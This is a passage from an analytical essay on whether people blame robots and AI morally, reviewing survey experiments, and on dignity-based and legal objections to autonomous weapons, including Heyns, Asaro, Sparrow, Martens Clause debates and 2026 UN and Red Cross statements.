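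These participants were willing to blame a robot, but they didn't hold it to the human standard. They seem to have required the robot to minimise deaths, which they didn't require of the repairman. This counts against a simple version of Lin's warning, that people just apply the human standard to robots. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, later compared Japanese and American participants and found that people in both countries gave more blame to robots that failed to intervene. The two groups differed somewhat in how far they treated robots as moral agents.

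Participants in the 2015 experiments weren't shown what the robot looked like, so some may have pictured a machine and others a human figure. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) added drawings to the story. The agent was a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI, and the text for the two robots was identical. Participants rated blame on a slider from zero to "the most blame possible". The table shows how many more points of blame they assigned for intervening than for doing nothing. A negative number means more blame for doing nothing.

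| | Human | Mechanical robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (633 people; neutral wording) | 20.1 | −7.4 | 10.3 |
| Experiment 2 (941 people) | 18.1 | 13.4 | More for intervening |
| Experiment 3 (423 people; version with a picture) | 17.7 | −5.1 | Similar to the human |

In Experiments 1 and 3, participants judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human, but they judged the mechanical robot differently. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that a humanlike appearance encourages people to treat a robot as they would a person. They suggested that the drawing of the mechanical robot made people think of something more rational and less troubled by guilt.

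If this result holds up, it is the closest thing to direct support for Lin's warning, but the evidence is weak. To show that appearance matters, one has to compare the two robots with each other, not just find that the mechanical robot differed reliably from the human while the humanoid robot didn't. In Experiment 1, the direct comparison gave *p* = 0.11, so if the drawings made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in nine. In Experiment 3, even the gap between the mechanical robot and the human gave *p* = 0.08.

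Experiment 2 had the most participants and didn't reproduce the pattern at all. Malle and Scheutz report this openly and correctly point out that a small but real effect will sometimes fail to show up, but a failed replication is also what one would expect if there were no effect. The pattern in Experiment 1 was also fragile, since it disappeared when the text described directing the train "toward the single miner".

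The stationary AI also counts against the idea that people apply human standards to machines that look human. It looked less human than either robot, yet participants' pattern of blame for it matched their pattern for humans. Malle and Scheutz suspect that most people have no clear picture of an AI and fall back on their general sense of right and wrong, but say they have no evidence for this yet.

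Participants also explained each rating, and some wrote that a machine can't be to blame or that its programmers were responsible. These refusals are a more direct test of whether a human shape encourages people to see a machine as a moral agent. If it does, fewer participants should have objected to blaming the humanoid robot. But the rate of refusal didn't vary with the type of machine in the first two experiments. In the version of the third experiment with pictures, 45 per cent refused to blame the AI, compared with 26 per cent for the two robots. A robot body may therefore make people more willing to blame a machine, but these results show no sign that making the body humanlike has any further effect.

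### A pilot, a drone and an AI

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz moved the dilemma to a military setting in *AI in the Sky* (2019). In three surveys, participants read about a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. A strike would risk a child's life, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack.

Many respondents refused to judge the machines morally at all. Twenty-eight per cent weren't comfortable judging the AI, and 49 per cent weren't comfortable judging the drone. The words may account for much of the difference, because "artificial intelligence" suggests something that thinks, while "drone" suggests an aircraft.

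The respondents who were willing to judge the machines applied the same norms to them as to the pilot. This finding supports Lin less strongly than it first seems to, because it leaves out everyone who thought that moral standards don't apply to a drone. It shows only that people who accept a machine as a moral agent hold it to human standards.

Even these respondents blamed the pilot and the machine differently. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz think this is because people see a pilot as part of a social structure that can justify what he does. A pilot who launches a missile might say that his commanders approved the strike. People less readily see a machine as part of such a structure, so they explain and excuse its decisions in other ways.

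### Whether people want machines to decide

Someone can be willing to judge a machine's decision and still think that people should never have let the machine make it. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked Americans and Canadians how acceptable it is for machines to make moral decisions. Each of the four studies in the table recruited about 240 people online. One group read about a human decision-maker and the other about a machine, and everyone rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to decide.

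| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A missile strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the missile study, a drone over Baghdad spots a man who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either a computer called CompNet or an officer called Colonel Jones decides to fire. The missile misses the man and kills four children on their way to school. Participants thought it much less acceptable for CompNet to make this decision than for Colonel Jones, although the outcome was the same. In other studies, this aversion to machine decisions persisted when the decisions turned out well, so people can't just have been assuming that machines make worse choices.

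Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to how little mind people see in machines. Participants rated CompNet's capacity to think and plan at 2.63 out of 5 and its capacity to feel at 1.16, compared with 3.62 and 3.28 for the colonel. These ratings statistically accounted for most of the difference in acceptability. The story described CompNet as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which would lower ratings of its capacity to feel. But participants in the parole study, which had no such sentence, still rated the computer's capacity to feel at only 1.20.

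This analysis can't establish what causes the aversion. People who dislike machine decisions for some other reason may also rate a machine's mind lower. When Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of feeling, the aversion didn't go away. Limiting the machine to giving advice reduced it more. Stressing the machine's expertise also helped, but only when they made its advantage over humans very obvious.

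These results matter for Lin's argument because the participants objected to CompNet without personifying it. They saw very little mind in it, as Heyns does in autonomous weapons. The results don't show that the objection is sound, and whether public feeling has legal weight under the Martens Clause is a separate question.

### Guilty minds

People usually blame someone for what he knew or wanted, as well as what he did. Lawyers call a guilty state of mind *mens rea*. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people attribute such states to robots. Its 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis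 knew about the pollution and whether it harmed anyone. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered.

Participants thought the act was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Their judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less in most versions. They agreed to about the same extent that the robot and the employee knew they would pollute the groundwater.

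The last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the story had just told participants that Jarvis knew. To check whether people meant it literally, Stuart and Kneer also offered weaker descriptions, such as "knew" in quotation marks or only having had information. Participants didn't switch to a metaphorical sense of the word. This makes it harder to dismiss their answers as figurative, though probably few people taking an online survey thought hard about what the quotation marks meant.

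Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. People tend to blame other humans more when outcomes are worse. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people implicitly sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame once someone has been hurt. The explanation is attractive, but the effect was small. It was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.078). The blame question also concerned only Jarvis, so it is unclear whether people were blaming the robot's owners instead.

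Lin claims that people apply human standards to robots without noticing, so an experiment can't test the claim just by asking people what they think of a robot. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Jaime Banks that comes closer to testing it. On standard psychological tests, people attributed mental states to robots and humans equally when both behaved the same way. But when Banks asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, roughly 60 per cent said no. In another study that Stuart and Kneer cite, 20 people in a brain scanner interacted with a computer, two kinds of robot and a person. The brain regions that people use to think about other minds were more active when the partner was more humanlike.

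Some of this has a harmless explanation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out that we often predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, which he calls taking the intentional stance. A driver who sees a self-driving car's indicator flash thinks the car "wants" to change lanes, and makes room. This is quicker than thinking about the car's software, and the driver needn't believe that the car wants anything. But blame requires more than prediction, so a driver who goes on to resent the car for pushing in has gone beyond what the intentional stance can justify.

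### Punishing robots and wronging them

Some people want to punish machines as well as blame them. Lima and colleagues found in a survey that people want to punish automated agents for wrongdoing but think punishment is unworkable when the agent has no conscious experience (summarised in Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh, *Should Robots Have Standing?*, 2022).

People can consistently want to punish a robot and doubt that punishment would work. A man who stubs his toe and kicks the table knows that the table won't learn from it, and the wish to punish a robot may be equally automatic. It may also be a wish that somebody be held responsible for the harm, which people direct at the robot because the survey asked about robots. If so, a fine for the manufacturer might satisfy them better than any penalty for the machine. Lima and colleagues' finding gives legislators little reason to invent punishments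 for robots, since the people who want them doubt that they would work.

People can also imagine robots as victims. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, asked 442 people in the United States, roughly representative of the population, how people might treat a robot well or badly. Each participant first watched a video of one of three robots. One had a human face, one looked like a six-legged spider and one was a stationary machine with a single eye. All three introduced themselves in the same words and the same female voice. Banks then asked each participant for stories about three of six topics: care or harm, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty.

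Participants easily came up with stories for all three robots. They described damage to a robot's body, corruption of its information, recognition as a person and worship as a god. Banks suggests that how far people see a robot as a moral patient may depend on whether they uphold or blur the boundary between humans and machines.

But Banks asked people to imagine a robot being wronged, and people can imagine wronging almost anything, even a teddy bear. The stories show which kinds of mistreatment make sense to people, not how much they would care if they saw one. She also didn't design the study to compare the robots' shapes. In earlier research that she reviews, people felt more empathy for very humanlike robots than for machine-like ones. Other work she cites suggests that people sometimes infer that something has a mind because they have watched it suffer, rather than pitying it because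 they already think it has one. That would explain why a cry from the kicked care robot can affect people so strongly.

People who feel this kind of sympathy don't necessarily support legal rights for machines. Martínez and Winter (also summarised by Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh) asked American adults to assume that an AI was sentient, and only about a third were likely to endorse giving it personhood and legal standing. Someone can consistently think that it is wrong to hurt a sentient machine but that the machine shouldn't be able to sue, as many people think about dogs.

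### Errors, or a practice that is changing

The experiments give fairly good evidence that people apply moral terms to machines, and that their judgements depend on how someone describes the machine. The evidence that humanlike looks change moral judgement is weaker. Most participants were Americans answering online questions about invented cases. Asking "How much blame does the robot deserve?" also suggests that it may deserve some. Malle and Scheutz expected people's responses to change as real robots and their portrayal in the media changed. The experiments predate everyday conversation with chatbots, so the exact percentages may well be out of date.

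Experiments of this kind can't show that a judgement is correct. Medieval courts put pigs on trial, and a survey at the time might have found plenty of support for convicting them. But experiments can reveal inconsistency. If people blame two robots differently when only the drawing has changed, and the drawing tells them nothing relevant, at least one of their judgements is wrong. A human shape might be relevant, because a company that builds a face may also have built in better social skills. In the third experiment by Malle and Scheutz, however, the drawings didn't affect what participants thought robots in general could feel or do.

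The results can be read as showing that people make a mistake that designers should try to prevent. In Stuart and Kneer's version, people rightly see that a robot pursues goals, wrongly infer that it has mental states, and then blame it because of those states. The mistake could do harm. In a release from NC State, Douglas Gillan, who co-authored a study of how a robot's autonomy affects blame, asks whether employers will want robots that can take the blame for errors, since this makes it harder to hold human employees accountable.

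It isn't clear how designers could prevent people from judging robots morally. Some people propose removing military robots' faces, but that would not affect judgements of the drone and the AI in the missile dilemma. Many respondents judged these morally, though neither was described as humanlike. Explaining the software may backfire. In a study that Stuart and Kneer cite, people who were told about an AI system's algorithm saw more mind in the system and blamed it more. In *Holding Robots Responsible*, Bigman, Waytz and colleagues expect such judgements to depend on a robot's apparent awareness of its situation, its intentions and its free will, as well as on its human likeness. Engineers can easily change a robot's shape, but a useful autonomous robot will nearly always seem aware of its surroundings.

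On the other reading, the results show how moral practice might reasonably extend to new members. Dane Gogoshin, whose essay Gunkel, Gerdes and Coeckelbergh also introduce, grants that robots lack the consciousness and empathy that philosophers usually require for responsibility. But people often treat robots that follow rules as responsible members of the community, and Gogoshin proposes new forms of accountability to accommodate these robots. The treatment of companies offers some support for this, because people readily blame them and courts hold them liable even though a company has no feelings of its own.

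The comparison with companies is of limited help, because blame for a company reaches directors who can change its rules. When people blame a robot, only those who build or run it can respond, and it would be more efficient to blame them directly. If a robot could change its behaviour in response to criticism, criticising it would have some point. But the criticism would then be a kind of training, and people can train a dog without thinking it deserved blame.

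Extending human moral standards to robots is most reasonable for standards of conduct. In the fertiliser study, people called the act about equally wrong whether a man, a company or a robot had done it, and people can agree that a robot shouldn't poison the groundwater without attributing a mind to it. It is harder to justify blaming or punishing a machine that has no moral capacity. Many ordinary people seem to see this difference. In the first coal-mine experiment with drawings, 17 per cent of participants objected to calling a machine's decision morally wrong, while 36 per cent objected to blaming the machine for it.

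## Whether being killed by a machine violates human dignity

Suppose the soldier at the checkpoint doesn't lay down his rifle but comes up the road firing at the troops behind the barrier. No civilians are nearby, and the robot correctly identifies him as an attacker and kills him with one shot. A human sentry could lawfully have done the same, so the robot has met the standard of conduct and nobody has committed a crime. Many critics of autonomous weapons think the army has still wronged this man, because it let something that couldn't grasp what a life is worth kill him. They think this violates his dignity, the worth that every human being has regardless of merit and that others must respect.

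### Reflection, data and mercy

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns argues that fully autonomous weapons violate the rights to life and dignity even if they save many lives. He separates the question of whether machines can choose targets properly from the question of whether they should. To answer the first, he imagines a kind of Turing test in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell whether a human or a machine was responsible. Heyns would reject a fully autonomous weapon even if it consistently did as well as people, while someone who cares only about results would accept it. He does accept weapons under "meaningful human control", where people remain the real decision-makers. A drone pilot is already far away from the people he kills, but with an autonomous weapon, Heyns says, humans are psychologically absent as well,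 because nobody decides on the spot to open fire.

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force. In Asaro's view, a human must make an informed decision each time, even if the machine would make measurably fewer mistakes. If a machine were better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, Asaro would have it advise the soldiers. *Shaking the Foundations*, by Human Rights Watch, adds that a machine can't comprehend the value of a life or the significance of its loss.

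The critics make at least three claims, and a person can accept some without the others. One claim, which is Human Rights Watch's main concern, is that nobody reflected on this man's death before it happened.

Another argument that being killed by a machine violates human dignity is that the weapon treats the person as data. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), takes this view in an interview reported in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. Sensors capture a person, algorithms analyse the data, and this process determines whether he lives. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) explains that such a weapon fires when its surroundings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user doesn't choose the particular person, or the exact time and place.

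The remaining claim is that the man had nobody to appeal to for mercy. In Reuters' *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars*, Yves Daccord, then the ICRC's director-general, said that machines lack the compassion that complex ethical decisions require. George Orwell later described an enemy soldier he saw while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, who ran half-dressed along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, because a man in that state looked to him like a fellow creature. The law would have allowed the shot, and a robot that recognised enemy soldiers perfectly would presumably have taken it.

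### How far the category-mistake reply reaches

Lin's reply defeats the claim about reflection if that claim means that the robot should have thought about the man's life. Human Rights Watch is right that machines don't comprehend the value of life, but this is an objection only with the added premise that people shouldn't leave decisions about killing to something that can't comprehend that value.

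The claim that machines reduce people to data doesn't personify the machines, since computers do process data, so Lin's reply doesn't answer it. But turning a person into data needn't be disrespectful. A hospital scanner does it to patients and saves their lives, and a human gunner looking through a thermal sight sees a warm shape, not a face. As Heyns himself notes, the laws of war also let commanders target people for their status or conduct without identifying them as individuals. An enemy soldier asleep in his barracks, for example, may lawfully be killed because of the army he belongs to. Critics therefore have to say that data processing is wrong when it alone determines whether someone is killed, and their objection is then really that no human being considered that person.

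Lin's reply doesn't refute the claim about mercy either, because saying that a man can't plead with a robot describes what he has lost and attributes no attitude to the robot. It's harder to say how much he has lost. If mercy matters because it saves people, a robot could give him a better chance of surviving. Heyns gives the example of a frightened soldier who shoots at an unknown person at once, where a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. An army could also program its robots to spare anyone who is running away. Critics may answer that mercy is worth having because it comes from someone who sees a fellow human being. But a sentry who is capable of mercy is also capable of hatred, and the man can't choose how the sentry will treat him.

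### Nagel's principle and Sparrow's doubt

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) tries to find the basis of these complaints. He first concedes that autonomous weapons could sometimes tell military targets from others, since there are few civilians under the sea, and tanks, warships and air defences usually look different from civilian objects. If there is something wrong with using the weapons even in these cases, inaccuracy can't be the reason.

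Sparrow's explanation comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 article *War and Massacre*. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and that he should be able to recognise himself as its target. Nagel gives the example of a quarrel with a taxi driver over an excessive fare. Someone who argues about the fare is dealing with the driver, but someone who mocks his accent or lets down his tyres is not. The principle must allow some killing, or it would forbid all war. A sentry who shoots an attacker is responding to what the attacker is doing to him. If the sentry instead killed the attacker's children to break his will, he would be using the children and ignoring the attacker himself.

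On this view, a soldier who asks whether someone is a combatant acknowledges that the person might have a right not to be attacked, as well as classifying them. Sparrow says that when an autonomous weapon selects the target, this relationship between persons is missing, and in some fundamental sense no one decides whether the target should live or die.

Sparrow himself raises the main difficulty with this argument, which is that it treats the robot as the killer. That is questionable if the robot isn't a moral agent. We could equally regard it as a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. The officer doesn't know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, the victim's identity isn't even settled yet. If respect is possible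 in those cases, it is hard to see why it should be impossible with a robot. Sparrow adds that the comparison may only make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

Sparrow argues, however, that the more advocates of the weapons praise a robot for making complex decisions without human input, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out its commander's intention. An arms company can't consistently advertise a robot's judgement to generals and then tell a court that the robot is a mere tool.

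Sparrow thinks using the robot can still be disrespectful even if it is a tool, because convention partly determines what counts as respect. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of what it expresses. Herodotus tells of Greeks who burned their dead and Callatiae who ate theirs, each horrified by the other's custom. Both accepted a duty to honour the dead, but their customs determined how to do it. Sparrow believes people today would see sending a robot to kill someone as treating him like vermin. On this view, the officer does have a relationship with the man on the road, one of contempt.

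Sparrow admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics of these weapons might like. If the weapons aren't banned and armies use them until they become familiar, public revulsion may fade, as it did with artillery and submarines, and the argument would no longer hold. A wrong can plausibly depend on convention in this way, since a gesture stops being an insult once nobody takes it as one. But nobody could use such an argument to show that a society used to killer robots has made a mistake. It is also unclear whose conventions count if the army that sends the robot sees nothing wrong with it and the people under attack feel hunted like rats. Sparrow still considers the argument strong enough to justify a treaty.

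### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser look for a fault in killing by machine that doesn't depend on custom. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by other people's suffering but follows the laws of war perfectly, and a racist who enlists to kill members of a group he hates but kills only lawful targets. Most of us would be reluctant to send either man if a soldier with decent motives were available, even if all three would fire the same shots. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conclude that it matters morally whether those who kill in war act for the right reasons, which a machine can't do because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

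The racist is a poor comparison, since he has terrible reasons and the robot has none. The sociopath is closer, but people who are uneasy about him may be worrying about what he will do next, and it's hard to set this worry aside even when told to assume that he will behave. The robot also differs from both men in that someone else may supply the reasons. If a commander deploys it to protect a village from attack, and it does only what he intended, one could say that he used a machine to kill the attackers for a good reason. This again raises the question of whether the robot is a tool.

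Lin's reply doesn't refute this argument, because Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can grant that the robot breaks no duty. They object to sending into battle something that can't act for the right reasons. Their argument is also more flexible than Heyns's position, because a lack of good reasons can count against a weapon without being decisive. Using a machine that saved enough lives might still be permissible.

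### Hijacked aircraft and bugged homes

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that allowed its defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in February 2006. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects of a rescue operation, even though the passengers would probably die anyway. In March 2004 the same court had restricted police bugging of private homes. It held that police may not listen to the core of private life, such as an intimate conversation between spouses, however serious the crime they are investigating.

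Lin cites German law to argue that putting dignity above security isn't absurd, and the rulings do show that a state can violate someone's dignity while trying to save lives. But the 2006 case wasn't about machines, since a human pilot would have fired at the airliner. The court also found that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity. They had created the danger and could end it by giving up, so the state would be holding them responsible for their own choices. The armed man at the checkpoint is in the attackers' position, not the passengers'. The ruling also concerned peacetime, so it doesn't settle how soldiers may treat one another in war.

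One detail of the 2004 ruling is more useful to critics of autonomous weapons. The court said that the police might have to forgo purely automatic recording so that an officer could break off at any moment if the conversation became intimate. On this reasoning, protecting dignity may require a person to be present who can stop the machine, and the duty falls on the police rather than the tape recorder. However, the officer was needed for a practical reason, because no recorder at the time could detect when to stop. If one could, someone would have to explain what the officer's presence still added, and the critics face the same question about autonomous weapons.

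### The decision to delegate

The most defensible version of the dignity objection is that people wrong the victim when they let a machine decide whether to kill. Lin's reply doesn't answer this version, but critics still need to explain why delegating the decision is wrong.

Asaro offers two reasons. He argues first that nobody can legitimately give a machine the authority to use force, because a machine can't take on responsibility. In an army, this authority passes down from the commander-in-chief to the private, and whoever hands it on must oversee the person who receives it. Second, he compares killing with justice in the courts. Due process gives a person the right to question a rule, dispute how it applies to him and appeal to human understanding. If a judge let a machine pass every sentence, most defendants would feel wronged even if the sentences were correct, because no one had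 listened to them.

The comparison with courts is strongest when there is time for a hearing. An unarmed man stopped at the checkpoint might explain that the metal tube in his bag is part of a pump. The attacker who comes up the road firing gets no hearing from a human sentry either, so it is unclear what due process he loses when the army replaces the sentry with a robot.

Defenders of autonomous weapons also point out that artillery shells and mines don't deliberate. Critics can answer with Asaro's principle that a human must decide on each use of force. A battery commander who orders his guns to shell a particular hill this morning has made that decision, though he can't see who is there. A soldier who lays a mine has not, because the victim will set it off at some unknown time. The principle therefore allows artillery but not anti-personnel mines. Critics can accept that result, since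 most states have already renounced these mines under the Ottawa treaty.

Heyns makes the boundary less sharp. He says that a commander who sends a weapon only where there are no civilians has made the decision about distinction himself by choosing the terrain. The officer at the checkpoint could argue the same, because he decided that the robot should shoot anyone who fired on this post, on this road, today. The more narrowly he limits the place, the time and the target, the more the killing reflects his own decision. It reflects his decision much more when the robot guards a closed road for an afternoon than when it searches a city for a month.

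Having a human approve each shot doesn't guarantee much either. Asaro describes a badly trained operator who watches a list of targets scroll past and presses a button to confirm them. He thinks such a person may be no better than an automaton. He requires decision-makers to have training, information, enough time to deliberate and responsibility for the result. Few soldiers in a firefight have all of these. Asaro replies that we shouldn't lower our ideals just because people fall short of them under pressure. That is fair, but it means that putting a human in charge is only a first step, and a panicking young soldier may meet few of the other requirements.

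### When a machine would kill fewer people

The hardest cases for the objection are those in which a machine would save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose arguments Sparrow discusses, expects future robots to have better sensors than soldiers, to feel no fear or anger, and to accept more risk to confirm a target. If an army will attack a town either way, and its soldiers would kill thirty civilians while its robots would kill twenty, forbidding the robots on grounds of dignity means that ten more civilians die. They die at least partly so that enemy fighters won't be killed by a machine's decision, which would be very hard to defend to the civilians' families.

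Sparrow responds that soldiers who deliberately or negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse themselves by pointing out that others kill three. He is right about that, but his example doesn't show which of the two forces an army should send if it is going to send one.

He also considers whether civilians might prefer the robots. He thinks their consent would be coerced, since the army would in effect be telling them to accept the risk from its machines or face its troops. Coerced consent can't justify the attack. But if the attack will happen anyway, it seems odd to override what the civilians want in the name of human dignity.

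A better answer for the critics is to use the machine and keep the decision human. Suppose that a machine wrongly approves an attack on 2 per cent of the civilians it sees, and a soldier on 5 per cent. If the army fires only when both approve, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a civilian gets past both is

$$0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because soldiers tend to trust what the screen tells them, and the same smoke can mislead both. But the combination could still be safer than either alone. Sparrow identifies the cost, which is that a weapon that has to wait for a human loses speed and depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Dignity and saving lives therefore conflict mainly when there is no time or no connection. In those cases, I would say the number of lives has to count for something, and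 an absolute prohibition like Heyns's needs a stronger argument than the ones above.

### The Martens Clause and public opinion

Critics who want to turn the dignity objection into law often appeal to the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so these critics argue that the clause's "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" should apply. Sparrow mentions the clause as a possible legal basis for a ban. It suits his argument especially well because widespread revulsion would be evidence both that the weapons are disrespectful by current conventions and that the public conscience rejects them.

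Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. Some read it only as a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties don't cover a case. Others use its principles of humanity and public conscience to interpret unclear rules, and some think these principles can prohibit a weapon by themselves. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but in the same opinion it declined to find that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. That probably weakens the argument that the clause alone could outlaw robots that kill.

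Campaigners have tried to measure public conscience with surveys. In one, reported by Reuters, the polling company Ipsos questioned 18,795 people in 26 countries and found that six in ten opposed the development of fully autonomous lethal weapons. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points, but it is harder to know which weapons respondents had in mind. Someone who answered while imagining a robot roaming a city might not object to an automatic gun that shoots down missiles.

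Opposition to autonomous weapons also depends on the circumstances. In two survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop these weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups might do so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Their initial opposition may still have come partly from conscience, since many people who think lying is wrong would lie to save a friend. But when objections weaken because one's own side would benefit, self-interest is at least as good an explanation as moral principle.

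A conscience is also more than an opinion, because we normally expect it to survive reflection and to restrain people when they would rather act otherwise. A single question can't test for either. Researchers could test for these better by giving people the best arguments on both sides, asking again after some weeks, and asking whether they would accept the same weapon in enemy hands. Even a stable majority could be wrong, as Lin's example of the old disgust at blood transfusions suggests. But if the clause makes public conscience legally relevant, a settled and widely shared objection would have some legal weight even if philosophers couldn't justify it.

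### The Red Cross and the UN in late 2026

On 13 November 2026, shortly before states met in Geneva to review the CCW, UN human rights chief Volker Türk called for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026) reports that he saw them as a threat to the right to life, human dignity and accountability. He wanted to prohibit weapons that target people, as well as systems that humans can't fully understand, predict, explain or control.

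Common Dreams reports that one of Türk's reasons was that "machines cannot understand the value of human life". Lin's reply would apply to this sentence on its own, but Türk was asking governments to keep human judgement at the centre of decisions about force. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was less careful when he opened the conference and called the weapons "merciless". A weapon can't be merciless in the way a person can, and the word makes it sound as though the problem is the robot's character.

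The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, spoke to the Security Council on 24 November, after the conference had ended without a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the summary in Javan Online's *کمیته بینالمللی صلیب* (2026), she said that human judgement is still necessary to assess every attack, however accurate and lawful a system is. Her objection is close to Asaro's. It doesn't depend on attributing anything to the machine, and better software wouldn't resolve it.

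The ICRC wants to prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people directly, according to HeadTopics. Warships already carry systems that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and the dignity objection doesn't apply to destroying a missile. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, there was no known case of a fully autonomous weapon being used against human targets.

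Tanks are a harder case for this proposal. An autonomous weapon that targets a tank also kills the crew inside, possibly without anyone having decided that those particular people should die. If leaving such a decision to a machine violates the dignity of a soldier on foot, it is hard to see why it would not also violate the dignity of a soldier in a tank. There are good practical reasons to treat tanks separately, since they are easier to recognise than combatants and civilians rarely drive them. But those reasons concern whether a machine can find the right target, which Heyns separated from whether it should be allowed to kill.

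## To whom the laws of war apply when a machine attacks

Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). That could mean that the robot has to obey the law, or that people have to obey it when they use the robot.

### Who has the duties

Additional Protocol I places its duties on the parties to a conflict, which are usually states, and on the people who plan or decide on an attack. The International Criminal Court tries only human beings for war crimes.

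Both critics and defenders of autonomous weapons can accept that the laws of war apply to the people who use them. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls for a ban but says that the law requires people to use machines with restraint and respect for humanity, and doesn't require the machines themselves to be ethical or humane. Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, add that even a humanlike robot is legally equipment rather than a combatant, so it can't become a prisoner of war, and the enemy may destroy it as they would a truck.

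The checkpoint robot killed in a way that the rule on surrender forbids, but it broke no law, so saying that it violated the rule is only shorthand. If anyone broke the law, it was the army that posted the robot, or particular people in it. To find out who, we need to know which judgements they were legally expected to make and when.

### One attack on one road

Suppose the same army wants to stop enemy tanks from reaching a bridge. At six in the morning an officer launches an autonomous drone that will circle for three hours over ten kilometres of road and dive onto any tank it finds, without anyone approving the individual strikes. The road runs through farmland and past a village.

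The army's lawyers made the first judgement long before that morning, when they reviewed the drone under Article 36. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city, so firing them at cities in 1991 was unlawful, but an army could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, a drone that couldn't tell a tank from a tractor might pass the review if the army meant to use it only where there are no civilians and could keep it there, but it would fail if the army intended it for towns. The lawyers can't know in advance what will be on this road on a particular morning.

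*Distinction* requires the officer to make that judgement. Imagine that the drone recognises 99 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of tractors for tanks. Over a desert with five tanks and no tractors, it would attack nothing but tanks. If it's market day and 500 tractors are on the road along with the five tanks, the numbers of vehicles it can be expected to identify as tanks are

$$0.99 \times 5 = 4.95 \text{ tanks} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 500 = 5 \text{ tractors}.$$

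About half of its targets would then be farmers, even though the software is the same. Whether a weapon is accurate enough depends on where and when it will be used, and the officer has to find that out before the launch.

Someone must also decide how much doubt about a target is acceptable before the drone attacks. Schmitt says that doubt about whether someone is a civilian rules out an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker in the same situation hesitate. He thinks software could estimate how likely it is that someone is a lawful target, lowering the estimate if the sensors detect a child and raising it if the person is firing a weapon. Deciding how high the estimate must be to allow an attack is harder, since soldiers may reasonably accept more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. Schmitt therefore wants operators to be able to set the threshold for each situation,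 since a manufacturer can't account years in advance for local conditions such as a market day.

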